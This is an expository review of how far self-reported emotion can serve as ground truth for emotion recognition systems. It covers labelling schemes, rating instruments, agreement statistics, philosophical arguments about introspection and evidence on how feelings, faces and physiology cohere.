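# Self-reported emotion as ground truth: how accurately people label their feelings, and what this means for emotion recognition

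## What an emotion label records

Emotion recognition is the automatic inference of people's emotional states from their words, faces, voices or bodily signals such as heart rate and skin conductance. Researchers propose it for mental-health monitoring, driver safety, education and assistants that adapt to their users. Most current systems learn from large collections of recordings or texts in which somebody has labelled each item with an emotion. Developers treat those labels as correct and call them the ground truth. Some labels come from onlookers, and others from the people in the recordings, who reported how they felt. These reports are the closest thing anyone has to direct access to a feeling, but people answer questions about their feelings with varying care, insight and candour.

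Developers of emotion recognition systems use labels in both training and scoring. In training, the system guesses the emotion in each example, a formula (the loss) measures how far the guess is from the label, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to shrink the gap. In scoring, developers compare guesses with labels again, on examples they held back from training. *Audio System One Model* (2026) describes a speech system from October 2026. Its developers trained it on the individual votes of listeners in three collections of speech, one of which supplied 169,000 podcast clips. They then scored it on 28,759 other podcast clips, partly by how often it picked the emotion that most listeners had picked. A high score on that test means the system agrees closely with listeners, but it doesn't measure how well the system identifies what the speakers felt, because nobody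 asked the speakers.

Suppose a woman feels anxious while presenting a project update to her team. She slows down and flattens her voice to sound calm, but her colleagues think she sounds bored. A developer adding the recording to a training set could reasonably label it "anxious", "calm" or "bored".

### Categories and dimensions

Those three words are categories, the older and more familiar way to describe emotion. Many datasets start from the psychologist Paul Ekman's six (happiness, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise) and add a few. Others use many more. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, used 27 emotions plus "neutral". For *IEMOCAP*, a 12-hour collection of acted conversations, Busso and colleagues (2008) wanted enough categories to describe the emotions well, but not so many that raters would stop agreeing. They chose nine plus "other",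 and let raters select more than one. The nine don't include anxiety or boredom, so the presenter's feeling would probably be recorded as fear and her colleagues' impression as neutral.

The alternative is to place a feeling on a few continuous dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal (called "activation" in some papers) is how calm or activated the person feels. Russell's circumplex model arranges emotions around a circle on these two axes. *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (Schneider, Pavlitska et al., 2025) gives the example of anger and excitement, which are both high in arousal but differ in valence. Some datasets add dominance, the sense of being in control.

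On five-point scales, anxiety might be rated 2 for valence and 4 for arousal, calm 4 and 1, and boredom 2 and 1. By these ratings, the presenter and her colleagues agree that her feeling is unpleasant and differ only about how activated she is, whereas their category labels simply disagree. Schneider and colleagues, like some others, describe arousal as the strength of an emotion, but strength is a separate matter, since a person can be intensely sad and barely activated.

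### The instruments

People report their own feelings with a fairly small set of tools, of which word lists are the most explicit. The widely used Positive and Negative Affect Schedule has 20 words, ten for positive feelings and ten for negative ones. The person rates each word from "very slightly" to "very much" over a period the researcher chooses, from the present moment to the past year. The presenter could report her anxiety because the list includes "nervous" and "jittery", but it doesn't include "calm" or "bored".

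On simple rating scales, people give one number for each emotion or dimension. The affect grid combines two dimensions in a nine-by-nine square, with pleasantness running across and arousal running up, and people make a single mark on it. The grid is quick to use, but people can misread it. *Toward Emotion Recognition From Physiological Signals in the Wild* (Larradet, Niewiadomski and colleagues, 2020) describes a study that used a two-dimensional map of this kind. Participants thought the centre meant no arousal, while the researchers meant it as medium arousal, and the participants' marks did not correlate with their written comments.

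Picture scales avoid words. The Self-Assessment Manikin shows a row of small cartoon figures for each dimension of emotion, and the person picks the one that fits. *IEMOCAP* used a version with five figures per row, and *EmoGenie* (2026), a benchmark for emotion in generated images, used a nine-point version. IEMOCAP's raters used the manikin to judge other people, so the instrument alone does not determine whether a label is a self-report or an observer's judgment.

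Experience sampling, also known as ecological momentary assessment, mainly sets when people report their feelings. A phone prompts them during ordinary life, and they report how they feel at that moment. Larradet and colleagues cite one study that prompted people about 25 times a day over two days, and another group's recommendation to prompt every two hours or five times a day and let people volunteer extra reports. Frequent prompts catch more feelings but annoy people. People usually still answer each prompt on a scale or questionnaire. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026) criticises this reliance on scales and questionnaires as too narrow for the range of what people feel.

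### One presenter, several labels

At the meeting, the presenter's felt emotion is anxiety, and her intended emotion, the one she wants to get across, is calm. Her expressed emotion is whatever her slow, level voice conveys. Her perceived emotion, which is what her colleagues think she feels, is boredom.

Zhang, Essl and Mower Provost, in *Automatic Recognition of Self-Reported and Perceived Emotion*, use Brunswik's lens model, a general theory of perception, to explain how self-reported and perceived emotion can differ. A speaker expresses an emotional state through cues such as pitch, tempo and facial movements. Listeners have only these cues, which they combine into a judgement. Slow, level speech fits both calm and boredom, so listeners may judge a calm speaker to be bored.

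| Question | Who answers | Answer | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do you feel right now?" | The presenter | Anxious | Felt emotion |
| "What were you trying to convey?" | The presenter | Calm | Intended emotion |
| "How do you think you came across?" | The presenter | Calm | Her guess about others' perception |
| "How does she feel?" | Her colleagues | Bored | Perceived emotion |
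| "How did the talk make you feel?" | Her colleagues | Impatient, say | Emotion evoked in the listener |
| (none; her manager had told her to speak calmly) | Nobody | Calm | Assigned emotion |

Zhang and colleagues use the term "self-report label" for the answer to the third question, how people believe others will perceive their display. By that definition, the presenter's self-report is "calm", although she knows she is anxious. The fifth question matters for pictures, films and music. The annotators for *EmoGenie* worked from written definitions and examples that distinguished the emotion of a depicted person from the emotion evoked in the viewer.

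Expressed emotion has no row of its own because identifying it in a recording requires someone's judgement. Every dataset uses a substitute, and three papers from the autumn of 2026 use different ones. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the instruction an actor received. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) uses what the writer of a social media post thinks it conveys. EmoGenie uses the annotators' reading of a face and body. For the presenter, these three definitions of "expressed" would give calm, calm and bored, respectively.

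### Labels from a script or a stimulus

An assigned label is easy to collect because no one has to be asked what the emotion was. With actors, the label is the emotion they were told to perform. In RAVDESS, which *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) describes, 24 professional actors deliver set sentences in eight states, from calm to disgusted. *IEMOCAP* rejected using the requested emotion as the label because nothing guarantees that the actor produced it.

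Giordano and colleagues measured how often listeners' judgements matched the emotion actors were instructed to express in Emozionalmente, an Italian collection of 6,902 acted clips, each judged by five listeners. Single judgements matched the instruction 66.4% of the time. The most popular answer among the five matched it for 79.1% of clips, with neutral clips at 92% and fearful ones at only 67%. The instruction records what the actor was asked to express and the judgements record what listeners heard, so a mismatch does not show that anybody made a mistake. Giordano and colleagues therefore separate a label's authority (which observation defines success) from its reliability, roughly how consistently people produce it. Five colleagues could all hear boredom in a presenter who is anxious, so agreement among listeners does not establish what the speaker feels.

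In studies of audiences, the label comes from the stimulus. An experimenter shows a film clip that earlier viewers rated as sad, records the new viewer's heart rate and labels the recording as sadness. Researchers have built libraries of such material, including one of 956 pictures that 100 people rated for valence and arousal. Larradet and colleagues point out that one person may enjoy a horror film that frightens another, and that viewers do not always feel the emotion they see in a character. "This clip is sad" can mean that the character is crying, that earlier viewers reported sadness, or that the present viewer is sad. Only the last meaning describes the person whose heart rate is being recorded. Confusingly, *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (2025) calls this kind of label "intended", meaning the emotion that the stimulus or task was supposed to produce.

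### What "self-report" covers

Self-report labels come from tasks that differ a good deal, and datasets seldom advertise the difference.

The most direct self-report is a rating of what a person feels now. In the MuSE collection, people spoke for about two minutes at a time and then rated their own valence and arousal. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) calls these ratings momentary, but each pair covers a whole monologue. If a speaker's nerves settled halfway through, her ratings would not show the change.

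A second task is to recall a feeling later. ISEAR is a collection of 7,665 personal narratives about major emotional events, which *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) lists as self-reported. Its contributors described an occasion on which they had felt a given emotion. Bagdon and colleagues similarly named an emotion and asked participants for an event that had triggered it and that they had posted about. In both cases, participants start with the emotion word and then recall an event that fits it. The presenter might offer her meeting if a researcher asked for a time she felt fear, but would not think of it if the researcher asked for a time she felt anger.

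People can also rate their feelings afterwards while watching a recording of themselves. Park, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations*, had 32 students debate in pairs for ten minutes. Stopping the debate to ask about feelings would have disrupted it, so after a 15-minute break the students watched video of their own faces and upper bodies and entered ratings for every five seconds. They were told to report what they had felt, not what their faces showed, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that the footage may still have nudged them towards an observer's position. Someone who had looked bored but was not would have to trust her memory over the video. In IEMOCAP, six of the ten actors rated their own improvised scenes this way. El-Tawil and colleagues think the replay probably explains why those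 self-ratings are closer to observers' ratings than MuSE's are. The IEMOCAP actors were also performing, so it is unclear how much feeling they had to report.

Finally, people can label what their own text expresses. Participants in Li and colleagues' study uploaded social media posts from the past twelve months and ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed. If the presenter had written "Great session today!" that evening, she could truthfully label the post as joy, and this first-hand label would not record her anxiety.

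Bagdon and colleagues asked people both what they had felt at an event and what their post about it expressed. The main emotion differed between the two answers in about 10% of posts, from 2% of those expressing joy to 15% of those expressing disgust. Writers tended to leave out negative emotions they had felt and rarely added new ones. The true gap may well be larger, because they answered both questions in one survey, in some cases long after the event.

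### Two measures of agreement

Once two people have labelled the same material, researchers need a number for how far they agree. Raw percentages mislead when one label is common, because two people who both write "not anxious" nearly all the time will agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, the presenter might mark 30 of 100 short clips of herself as anxious while a colleague marks 20, with 10 clips in common. They also agree that 60 clips are not anxious, so observed agreement is 0.70. If each had assigned the same number of "anxious" labels at random, they would both say "anxious" for 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 of the clips and both say "not anxious" for 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so chance agreement is 0.62. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21, which means their agreement is not much better than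 chance.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For the outside raters of *IEMOCAP*, it was 0.27 over all speaking turns. It rose to 0.35 when the researchers merged happiness with excitement and moved the rare categories into "other". A kappa therefore depends partly on the categories used.

Ratings on a scale need a different measure. Ordinary correlation checks whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together and ignores whether they sit at the same level. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) counts both:

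CCC = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + squared difference of the means)

Suppose the presenter's arousal climbs over three moments of the talk, and she rates it 3, 4, 5 while a colleague rates it 1, 2, 3. The correlation is 1. Each set of ratings has a variance of 0.67, their covariance is also 0.67, and the means differ by 2, so the CCC is 1.33 / (1.33 + 4) = 0.25. A difference in spread also lowers the CCC, though by less in this example. If she had rated it 1, 3, 5 and the colleague 2, 3, 4, the CCC would be 0.8.

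El-Tawil and colleagues use the CCC both as the training loss and as the score, so a system is judged on how well it matches the level of the ratings as well as their ups and downs. Whether that is fair depends on why raters' levels differ. A rater who gives lower numbers may have heard a calmer person, or may just tend to use low numbers. Because of the second possibility, Park and colleagues subtracted each rater's most frequent rating before computing agreement (with a related coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha), which leaves only relative changes to compare. Neither choice is wrong, but numbers from the two procedures are not comparable.

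### Which datasets use which labels

Most labels in the field come from observers. Schneider and colleagues' survey covers 25 datasets with valence or arousal labels, published between 2008 and 2024. Thirteen have only observer labels, six have only self-reports, and six have both. AffectNet, a large set of face photographs from the web, has only observer labels. MAHNOB-HCI, for which 27 people watched videos while wearing sensors, has self-reports, and DEAP, a similar dataset, has both.

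Datasets that include bodily signals are more likely to have self-reports. In the survey's table, nine of the twelve datasets with any self-reports include bodily signals, compared with two of the thirteen without self-reports. Researchers who record these signals can ask the person wearing the sensor how they feel, while those who collect photographs and videos from the web have nobody to ask.

Such tallies are rough. The survey lists IEMOCAP as labelled only by observers, although the dataset also includes self-ratings by actors. It lists CLAS, a physiological dataset, the same way, but according to Park and colleagues, the CLAS labels came from the stimuli and from participants' success at set tasks. Anyone who plans to reuse a dataset should check its protocol for the wording of the question.

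*Fluent but Unfeeling* notes that many text benchmarks also rely on experts or crowdworkers to infer the writer's emotion, with ISEAR among the exceptions. The imbalance is greater in speech. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) presents 409 hours of podcast speech from more than 3,600 speakers, in which at least five raters judged every speaking turn. El-Tawil and colleagues know of only two speech collections in which speakers rated their own valence and arousal: MuSE, with 10 hours, and the self-rated part of IEMOCAP, with just under three. K-EmoCon would be a third, since its 173 minutes of debate include sound. The three total about 16 hours.

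## Can a person be wrong about a feeling?

Developers who treat self-reports as ground truth rely, usually without spelling it out, on an argument like this:

1. The label should capture what the person feels.
2. The person has access to that feeling that nobody else has.
3. The person can put it into the words or numbers on offer.
4. The person answers sincerely.
5. So the person's report is the best available truth about the feeling.

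The argument for relying on self-report holds even if people are sometimes wrong about their feelings, as long as they are right more often than anyone else could be. But it doesn't establish how accurate self-reports are, since they could be more accurate than every alternative and still be wrong a third of the time.

The opening premise does not hold for some datasets, such as those in which writers label what their posts express. Even when the question is about feelings, "emotion" can mean either a passing state or a lasting disposition. Skidelsky, in *What can we learn from happiness surveys?*, points out that a man who is jealous of his boss need not be feeling anything at the moment. He is disposed to feel and act in certain ways when his boss comes up, but if asked on a quiet Sunday how he feels, he could truthfully answer "relaxed". People are more likely to be right about a passing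 state than about a lasting disposition, so passing states are the fairest test of whether people have special access to their emotions.

### The case for first-person authority

Jäger (2009), in *Affective Ignorance*, collects some 350 years of statements in favour of the view that people have special access to their own feelings. John Stuart Mill thought that the most ordinary person knows his or her own feelings far better than anyone else can. William Alston described, without fully endorsing, the view that an angry person knows of the anger just by being angry, which nobody else can do. The presenter's colleagues had to infer her mood from her voice and got it wrong, while she didn't have to infer it at all. Donald Davidson argued more modestly that sincere statements about one's present state of mind can be mistaken, but carry an authority that statements about other people, or about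 one's own past, do not.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), well-known sceptics about self-knowledge, argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. Yet they allowed that people at least know their own emotions better than an observer does.

Schwitzgebel notes in *Self-Ignorance* that the philosophers Sydney Shoemaker and David Chalmers go further and try to show that certain errors about one's own mind are impossible. Jäger distinguishes two such claims about emotions. "Self-intimation" means that anyone in an emotional state believes they are in it, and anyone not in it believes they are not. "Infallibility" means that people's beliefs about their own emotional states are always true.

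Self-intimation implies infallibility if people never hold two contradictory beliefs at once. Suppose the presenter believes she is calm, but she isn't. By self-intimation, she must also believe that she is not calm. These two beliefs contradict each other, so under that assumption she can't be wrong about being calm.

Self-intimation is hard to defend, though. It implies that people always have an opinion about their own emotions, but they often shrug when asked whether they are anxious or jealous. Jäger argues that a defender of first-person authority can't dismiss the shrug, because "I can't tell" is itself a sincere report about one's own mind. A five-point scale has no option for that answer, so someone who can't tell has to pick a number, which looks the same in the dataset as a confident one.

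A more radical defence of self-report is that interpreting a feeling helps to make it what it is. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that the brain creates emotions by making sense of bodily sensations with categories learned from past experience. Barrett's *Affective misattribution*, an endnote to a book, describes a time when she felt attraction in a coffee shop while she had the flu. The traditional view is that she misread her symptoms, but in her view this was no more a mistake than seeing a bee in a picture made of blobs.

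If Barrett is right, there is much less for a person to be wrong about. But people interpret their sensations in the moment and label them when a researcher asks. If the presenter experiences her pounding heart as anxiety and later ticks "calm" because her manager will see the form, the theory gives no reason to believe the form. The question can also prompt an interpretation she had not made. She might notice only a tight stomach during the talk, then experience it as anxiety when someone asks, "Were you anxious?" Her answer may be true when she gives it and still be the wrong label for the recording.

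### Emotions that go unnoticed

Jäger retells a story by the philosopher William Lyons about a professor, O'Reilly, who is so absorbed in a curriculum meeting that he doesn't realise how angry he is becoming with a colleague. He concludes that he must have been angry only after the colleague tells him there was no need to get so heated and he overhears someone else wondering why he got so angry. Jäger thinks O'Reilly is right to take their word for it.

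Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, describes a case that is harder to explain by inattention. His wife says he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He stops, sincerely looks for anger and finds none. He concludes that he is wrong, as he usually is in such situations, because she reads his face better than he introspects.

Neither story would persuade someone who trusts self-reports. Lyons stipulates that O'Reilly is angry. Schwitzgebel agrees with his wife that he was angry but doesn't say what makes her right, and he might only have looked angry.

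Schwitzgebel also makes a more general argument, asking whether joy is sometimes in the head and sometimes in the gut, whether it has one distinctive core, and whether emotional experience has a location at all. Most people find these questions hard, even while they are having the experience, though they can say at once how many wheels a car has. He regards the infallible judgements about one's own mind as trivially self-fulfilling. For example, thinking "I am thinking about my mood" makes it true, which takes no insight.

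However, the questions in emotion datasets are easier than Schwitzgebel's. A terrified person may not know where the terror is located and still be right to tick "afraid". Schwitzgebel accepts that some visual experiences are obvious, such as looking at a bright red object in good light, and strong emotions may be similar. People are more likely to be wrong about mild and long-lasting states.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that people often don't know how happy they are, partly because of what he takes happiness to be. In *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, Haybron (2022) describes it as consisting largely of dispositions, such as a readiness to be relaxed or cheerful. To know how happy she is, a person would have to know how easily her mood would lift or sink, which she can't tell from how she feels today. This is a problem for surveys that ask how happy people are in general,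 but much less of one for a prompt that asks how they feel now.

Haybron's other argument does concern current feelings. He thinks people get used to stress and stop noticing it. As evidence, he uses an experiment from 2000, which Jäger describes. Office workers spent three hours in a simulated office, some in quiet and some with low-level noise. The group exposed to noise showed significantly more physiological and behavioural signs of stress, but the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they felt worried, relaxed, frustrated or tense. In an earlier study, less experienced workers exposed to noise for a shorter time did report more stress than a quiet group. Jäger's explanation is that the experienced workers had adapted to the stress and no longer noticed it.

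Studies of "repressors" show a similar split. These are people who score low on an anxiety questionnaire and high on a test of defensiveness, which has items such as never hesitating to go out of one's way to help. They seemed to believe their flattering answers. They reported little or no distress when they faced aggressive or sexual phrases, or footage of industrial accidents, but their heart rate, skin conductance, speech and expressions changed at least as much as other people's.

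A critic could say that in both experiments the body was stressed but the person did not feel stressed, so the reports were correct. Jäger answers that the repressors' state resembled anxiety in everything except what they said about it, and that openly anxious people with the same reactions called it anxiety, so anyone who refuses to call it an emotion needs to explain why. This is a fair reply, but it supports only the claim that an emotion was present, not that the person felt it. A developer who wants to detect stress in drivers has reason to worry about labels like those of the office workers, though the same labels may be accurate if the goal is to detect felt stress.

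### Mistakes about causes

Critics of self-report often cite Nisbett and Wilson, who in their best-known experiment asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

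In another of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown, and rated its emotional impact on a seven-point scale. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out changed the average rating by less than 0.1 points, yet 86% of the students who had read the passage said it had increased the impact.

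The students were wrong about how the passage affected them, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they were wrong about how moved they were. Nisbett and Wilson needed their ratings of this to show that the passage made no difference. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a paper on the stocking experiment, similarly objects that critics have treated the causes of a mental process as the target of introspection, when the proper target is the process itself. If the presenter says, "I'm anxious because the new client is here", she may be right that she is anxious even if the client is not the cause.

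The separation is less clear for words such as "guilt", "jealousy" and "disappointment", which each involve a view of what the feeling is about. Someone who blames a bad mood on a colleague's promotion may call it envy when the cause is a poor night's sleep. They would be right that they feel bad, but "envy" would be a doubtful label. Valence and arousal ratings avoid this problem because they don't require people to say what the feeling is about.

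### Finding the words and answering sincerely

A person can know a feeling well and still have no good way to report it. Skidelsky mentions the argument that English speakers use "happy" more freely than Poles use its Polish counterpart, so a national difference in happiness scores could reflect a difference in vocabulary. Moulds, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures*, used a mood questionnaire with 16 adjectives but replaced "peppy", which British participants in pilot studies hadn't known, with "bubbly". People with alexithymia have marked difficulty identifying feelings as well as describing them.

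Moulds and colleagues mainly tested whether people report their moods sincerely. Researchers often induce a mood with pictures and music, then ask participants how they feel. Participants who have just seen pictures of war victims and heard the theme from *Schindler's List* can guess what answer the experimenter expects. Moulds and colleagues induced happy, neutral or sad moods in 121 people. Half of them rated how happy or sad each picture was, and the rest just looked. Both halves saw the same pictures, so if people were only giving the expected answer, rating the pictures should have made no difference to the moods they reported.

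Mood reports followed the pictures in both groups, but the gap between happy and sad was significantly smaller among people who had rated the pictures. Moulds and colleagues conclude that the reports were not entirely a product of expectations. However, they also mention another explanation, which weakens their evidence. People who had only looked at the pictures may have used the mood questionnaire to say how happy or sad the pictures were, and so exaggerated their own mood. That would produce the same result with no difference in feeling.

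### Two hard cases

In a recording of a heated discussion, a man shouts, "I'm not angry!" Most listeners would label the recording "angry" despite his denial. The recording may not contain the facts needed to determine whether his self-report is wrong.

| What is happening | Is "not angry" true of what he feels? |
|---|---|
| He feels angry and won't admit it | No, and he knows it |
| He feels hot and tense, and takes his anger for worry | No, on the traditional view; on Barrett's view it may really be worry |
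| He is angry, but too absorbed in the argument to feel it | Yes, although "angry" is also true of him |
| He is frightened, or shouting over a noisy fan | Yes |

Skidelsky argues that words like "fear" get their meaning partly from the situations and actions that go with them, so a person's behaviour can count against what he says he feels. His example is a man who says he respects a colleague but continually ignores her and puts her down. By this reasoning, shouting would also count as evidence, but a long pattern of behaviour is much better evidence than one raised voice, and most emotion datasets contain only short clips.

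The other hard case is arousal that could be fear or excitement. The presenter is waiting to begin, with a pounding heart and damp hands, and says she is excited. Someone who thinks fear is a distinct bodily state could hold that she is frightened and talking herself out of it. Barrett could hold that the presenter makes her pounding heart excitement by experiencing it as excitement. Both would expect her to rate her arousal as high, so they disagree about her category label but not her arousal rating. Valence is harder to rate because the wait could be pleasant and unpleasant at once.

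### The missing outside criterion

These disputes would end if researchers had a separate way to find out what somebody feels. If someone says the bath is 40 degrees, you can check with a thermometer. For emotion, researchers have tried several substitutes for a thermometer, but each depends on something uncertain.

A self-report could be checked against the situation, but the same film can please one viewer and frighten another. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) report the more general doubt that people may lack insight into their feelings or report them with bias, so it may never be possible to know how somebody truly feels.

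Researchers have to establish which bodily signals go with which feelings before they can use those signals to measure emotion, even though the signals look more objective than self-reports. In *How Do Amusement, Anger and Fear Influence Heart Rate*, participants rated their feelings after every film clip, and the researchers used these ratings to help decide what the heart data meant. Machine learning doesn't remove this problem. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* explains that researchers looking for an emotion's "signature" start with categories such as anger and fear, choose material they expect to evoke them, and train a classifier to tell the recordings apart. The classifier can't independently check those labels because it learned from them.

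Skidelsky thinks this problem can be solved as it was for temperature. People first judged temperature by touch. They trusted mercury thermometers because the readings broadly agreed with what their hands felt, and then used the thermometers to correct touch, for example when the same object felt cold to a hot hand and hot to a cold one. A new measure can occasionally correct an old one if the two mostly agree. If they always disagreed, nobody could say they measured the same thing. The question for emotion is therefore how closely feelings, facial expressions and bodily responses agree.

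### How well feelings, faces and bodies agree

Psychologists use the term coherence for the degree to which feeling, physiology and behaviour change together during an emotional episode. *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging* notes, citing work by Iris Mauss and colleagues, that coherence depends on which two are compared. In a 2005 experiment, Mauss and colleagues tracked all three second by second while people watched a film with amusing and sad parts. Reported feelings and facial behaviour rose and fell closely together, but physiological responses were only modestly related to either.

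Comparisons between people show a weaker link between reported feelings and facial expressions. In *Structural neuroanatomy of human facial behaviors*, participants watched a disgusting film clip, and 73% reported at least a little disgust. Those who reported more disgust did not furrow their brows more. The rank correlation was 0.002, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. It rose to 0.29 when the analysis included a wider set of facial movements and added surprise and awe to disgust. At that level, the two rankings shared roughly 8% of their variation (0.29 squared).

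The two findings are compatible. Some people move their faces a lot and others barely do, which blurs comparisons between people but not comparisons of one person's face from minute to minute. Group averages can also hide the problem. In *Elevated Facial Behavior Variability During Emotions Contributes to Better Functional Communication*, the feelings participants reported most strongly broadly matched the expressions they showed most strongly. For the disgusting clip, for instance, both were disgust. Group averages can match in this way even if the people who feel the most disgust don't show the most.

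Automatic face-reading software can also introduce errors. Moulds and colleagues filmed 99 of their participants and analysed the videos with a commercial program, FaceReader. The happy and sad groups reported different moods, but their face scores did not differ. In earlier tests, the program had correctly identified 79% to 88% of posed expressions but had failed to distinguish people viewing unpleasant pictures from people viewing neutral ones. The null result might therefore be due to the software, to faces that hardly moved, or to participants reporting moods they did not feel.

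The largest evidence on bodily signals comes from meta-analyses. In 2018, Siegel and colleagues combined 202 laboratory studies to test whether emotions such as disgust, sadness and fear each produce a distinct physiological pattern. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* reports that they could not confirm this. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* cites an earlier review of 134 studies, by Sylvia Kreibig, for the finding that anger changes the body in a fairly consistent direction, with a faster and less variable heartbeat and higher diastolic blood pressure. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because a consistent change from a neutral state may not be unique to one emotion. Fear can speed up the heart too, so a fast heartbeat may show that someone is not calm without showing that the person is angry.

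Brain scans haven't provided the missing criterion either. According to *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, researchers spent decades looking for a single region behind each emotion, without success. The amygdala, for example, is involved in fear but is neither necessary nor sufficient for feeling it. Researchers now look for patterns across many regions, but they identify these patterns from studies already sorted by emotion.

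### Two readings of the same mismatch

Basic-emotion theorists such as Ekman hold that a few emotions evolved as distinct responses, each with a characteristic expression and bodily changes. Constructionists such as Barrett hold that anger is a category covering many different states, with no shared bodily pattern. If someone reports anger while her face stays still and her heart rate hardly changes, the missing signs are some evidence against her report on the first view, but not on the second.

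A basic-emotion theorist can explain in several ways why a person who reports anger doesn't show the expected signs of it. The person may be hiding the anger, since people learn "display rules" about which emotions to show and when. Dawel and colleagues describe good evidence that the face can be controlled separately from feeling. Some patients with neurological damage can smile on request but don't smile spontaneously at something pleasant, and others have the reverse problem, so deliberate and spontaneous expressions must use partly separate nerve pathways. The experiment may also have provoked too little anger or recorded the signals badly. *How Do Amusement, Anger and Fear Influence Heart Rate* attributes the inconsistent results of early research to faults like these. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes a milder version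 of the theory, in which bodily responses vary from one instance of anger to the next but still have a typical pattern that identifies them.

Constructionists don't expect anger to always produce the same face or heart rate, because anger at a manager in a meeting and anger at a driver on the motorway call for different actions. Moulds and colleagues conclude from this that self-reports should have priority over supposedly objective markers, and that it therefore matters even more whether the reports are biased.

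More examples of the mismatch won't decide between the two camps, because both can explain it, but better experiments might. If basic-emotion theorists are right, feelings and bodily responses should agree more closely when emotions are strong, people have no reason to hide them and the recordings are good, whereas constructionists would still expect considerable variety. The failure to find distinct patterns across 202 studies favours the constructionists, although laboratory emotions are often mild, which may explain part of that failure.

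If a person reports feeling calm while her heart races, a developer who accepts the basic-emotion view has some evidence that the label is wrong, though coffee or a flight of stairs would also explain the heart rate. A developer who accepts the constructionist view has hardly any evidence against the label.

### The partial tests that remain

Researchers have no decisive check on whether a report is true, but they can look for signs of error, such as inconsistency. If the presenter watches the same recording of herself twice and reports anxiety once and boredom once, at least one report is probably wrong. Repeated ratings of the same material often agree only in part. Consistent reports can still be inaccurate, however, because a repressor could deny being anxious every time.

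Another test is whether the report fits the situation. Skidelsky cites a study by Andrew Oswald and Stephen Wu, who found that people report more happiness in US states with a better quality of life, as measured by factors such as sunshine, commuting times and crime. This supports self-reports as a whole but is little evidence that any one of them is accurate. A surprising answer may still be right. Louisiana ranked high for life satisfaction even after Hurricane Katrina, so the researchers checked other data and found that it had also ranked high before the storm. To test reports of individual feelings, researchers can ask people how they judged an event, for instance as unfair or threatening, and see whether the judgement predicts the emotion word they choose. But the same person gives both answers and may make them match.

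The third test is whether reports predict what people do later, and the older evidence is discouraging. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people afraid of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound was fake, and it stayed steady whenever a snake appeared. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sound wasn't their heartbeat, but they did not report being less afraid of snakes. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed a group of similar experiments and found that most had changed people's behaviour or physiology with no significant change in what they reported. They also asked the investigators for the correlations between reports and behaviour. Only three could supply them, and all three correlations were close to zero.

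Those results don't prove that the reports were false. Someone can walk up to a snake because she is less afraid, or because she is just as afraid but thinks she can cope. Behaviour is more informative when it repeats and when other explanations are easy to rule out. If the presenter says she enjoys speaking to the team but finds a reason to avoid it every month, it would be reasonable for her and her colleagues to doubt that she enjoys it.

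## How consistently people rate the same feeling

Researchers can measure how much a person's repeated ratings of the same feeling vary, even without an outside check on the feeling. From that variation, they can work out the highest score a perfect emotion recognition system could get when tested against such ratings.

### True scores and random error

Classical test theory, the standard framework for this, treats every rating as a sum of two parts:

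observed rating = true score + random error

Suppose the presenter's true anxiety score is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. She might enter 66 on one attempt and 57 on another, which are errors of +6 and −3. Random errors fall on both sides of the true score, so over many attempts they would average out to zero. *Reliability for single item measures* (Leertouwer and Schuurman, 2025) gives some mundane causes, such as people getting distracted, or having fingers too big for the slider and settling for a number near the one they meant.

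A person's "true score" is the average rating she would give if she could rate the same moment over and over without remembering her earlier answers. The name is slightly misleading because this average includes any consistent bias. If the presenter always plays down her anxiety by 10 points, her true score is 10 points below what she feels, and that gap doesn't count as random error.

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true scores:

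reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed ratings

If the ratings have a variance of 100 and random error accounts for 27, reliability is 73/100, or 0.73. Reliability therefore depends on how much the feelings vary as well as how big the errors are. Bathroom scales with random errors of a kilo can still sort a group of adults by weight, but they can't track one person's daily changes of 200 grams.

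### Rating a feeling again before it changes

The usual way to estimate reliability is to give people the same test twice. Leertouwer and Schuurman give the example of a memory test taken twice in two weeks. Memory ability hardly changes in that time, so any difference between the scores counts as error. But anxiety about a presentation can disappear within an hour. If a presenter rates her anxiety at 60 before her talk and 20 after it, an ordinary retest would count that real change as error.

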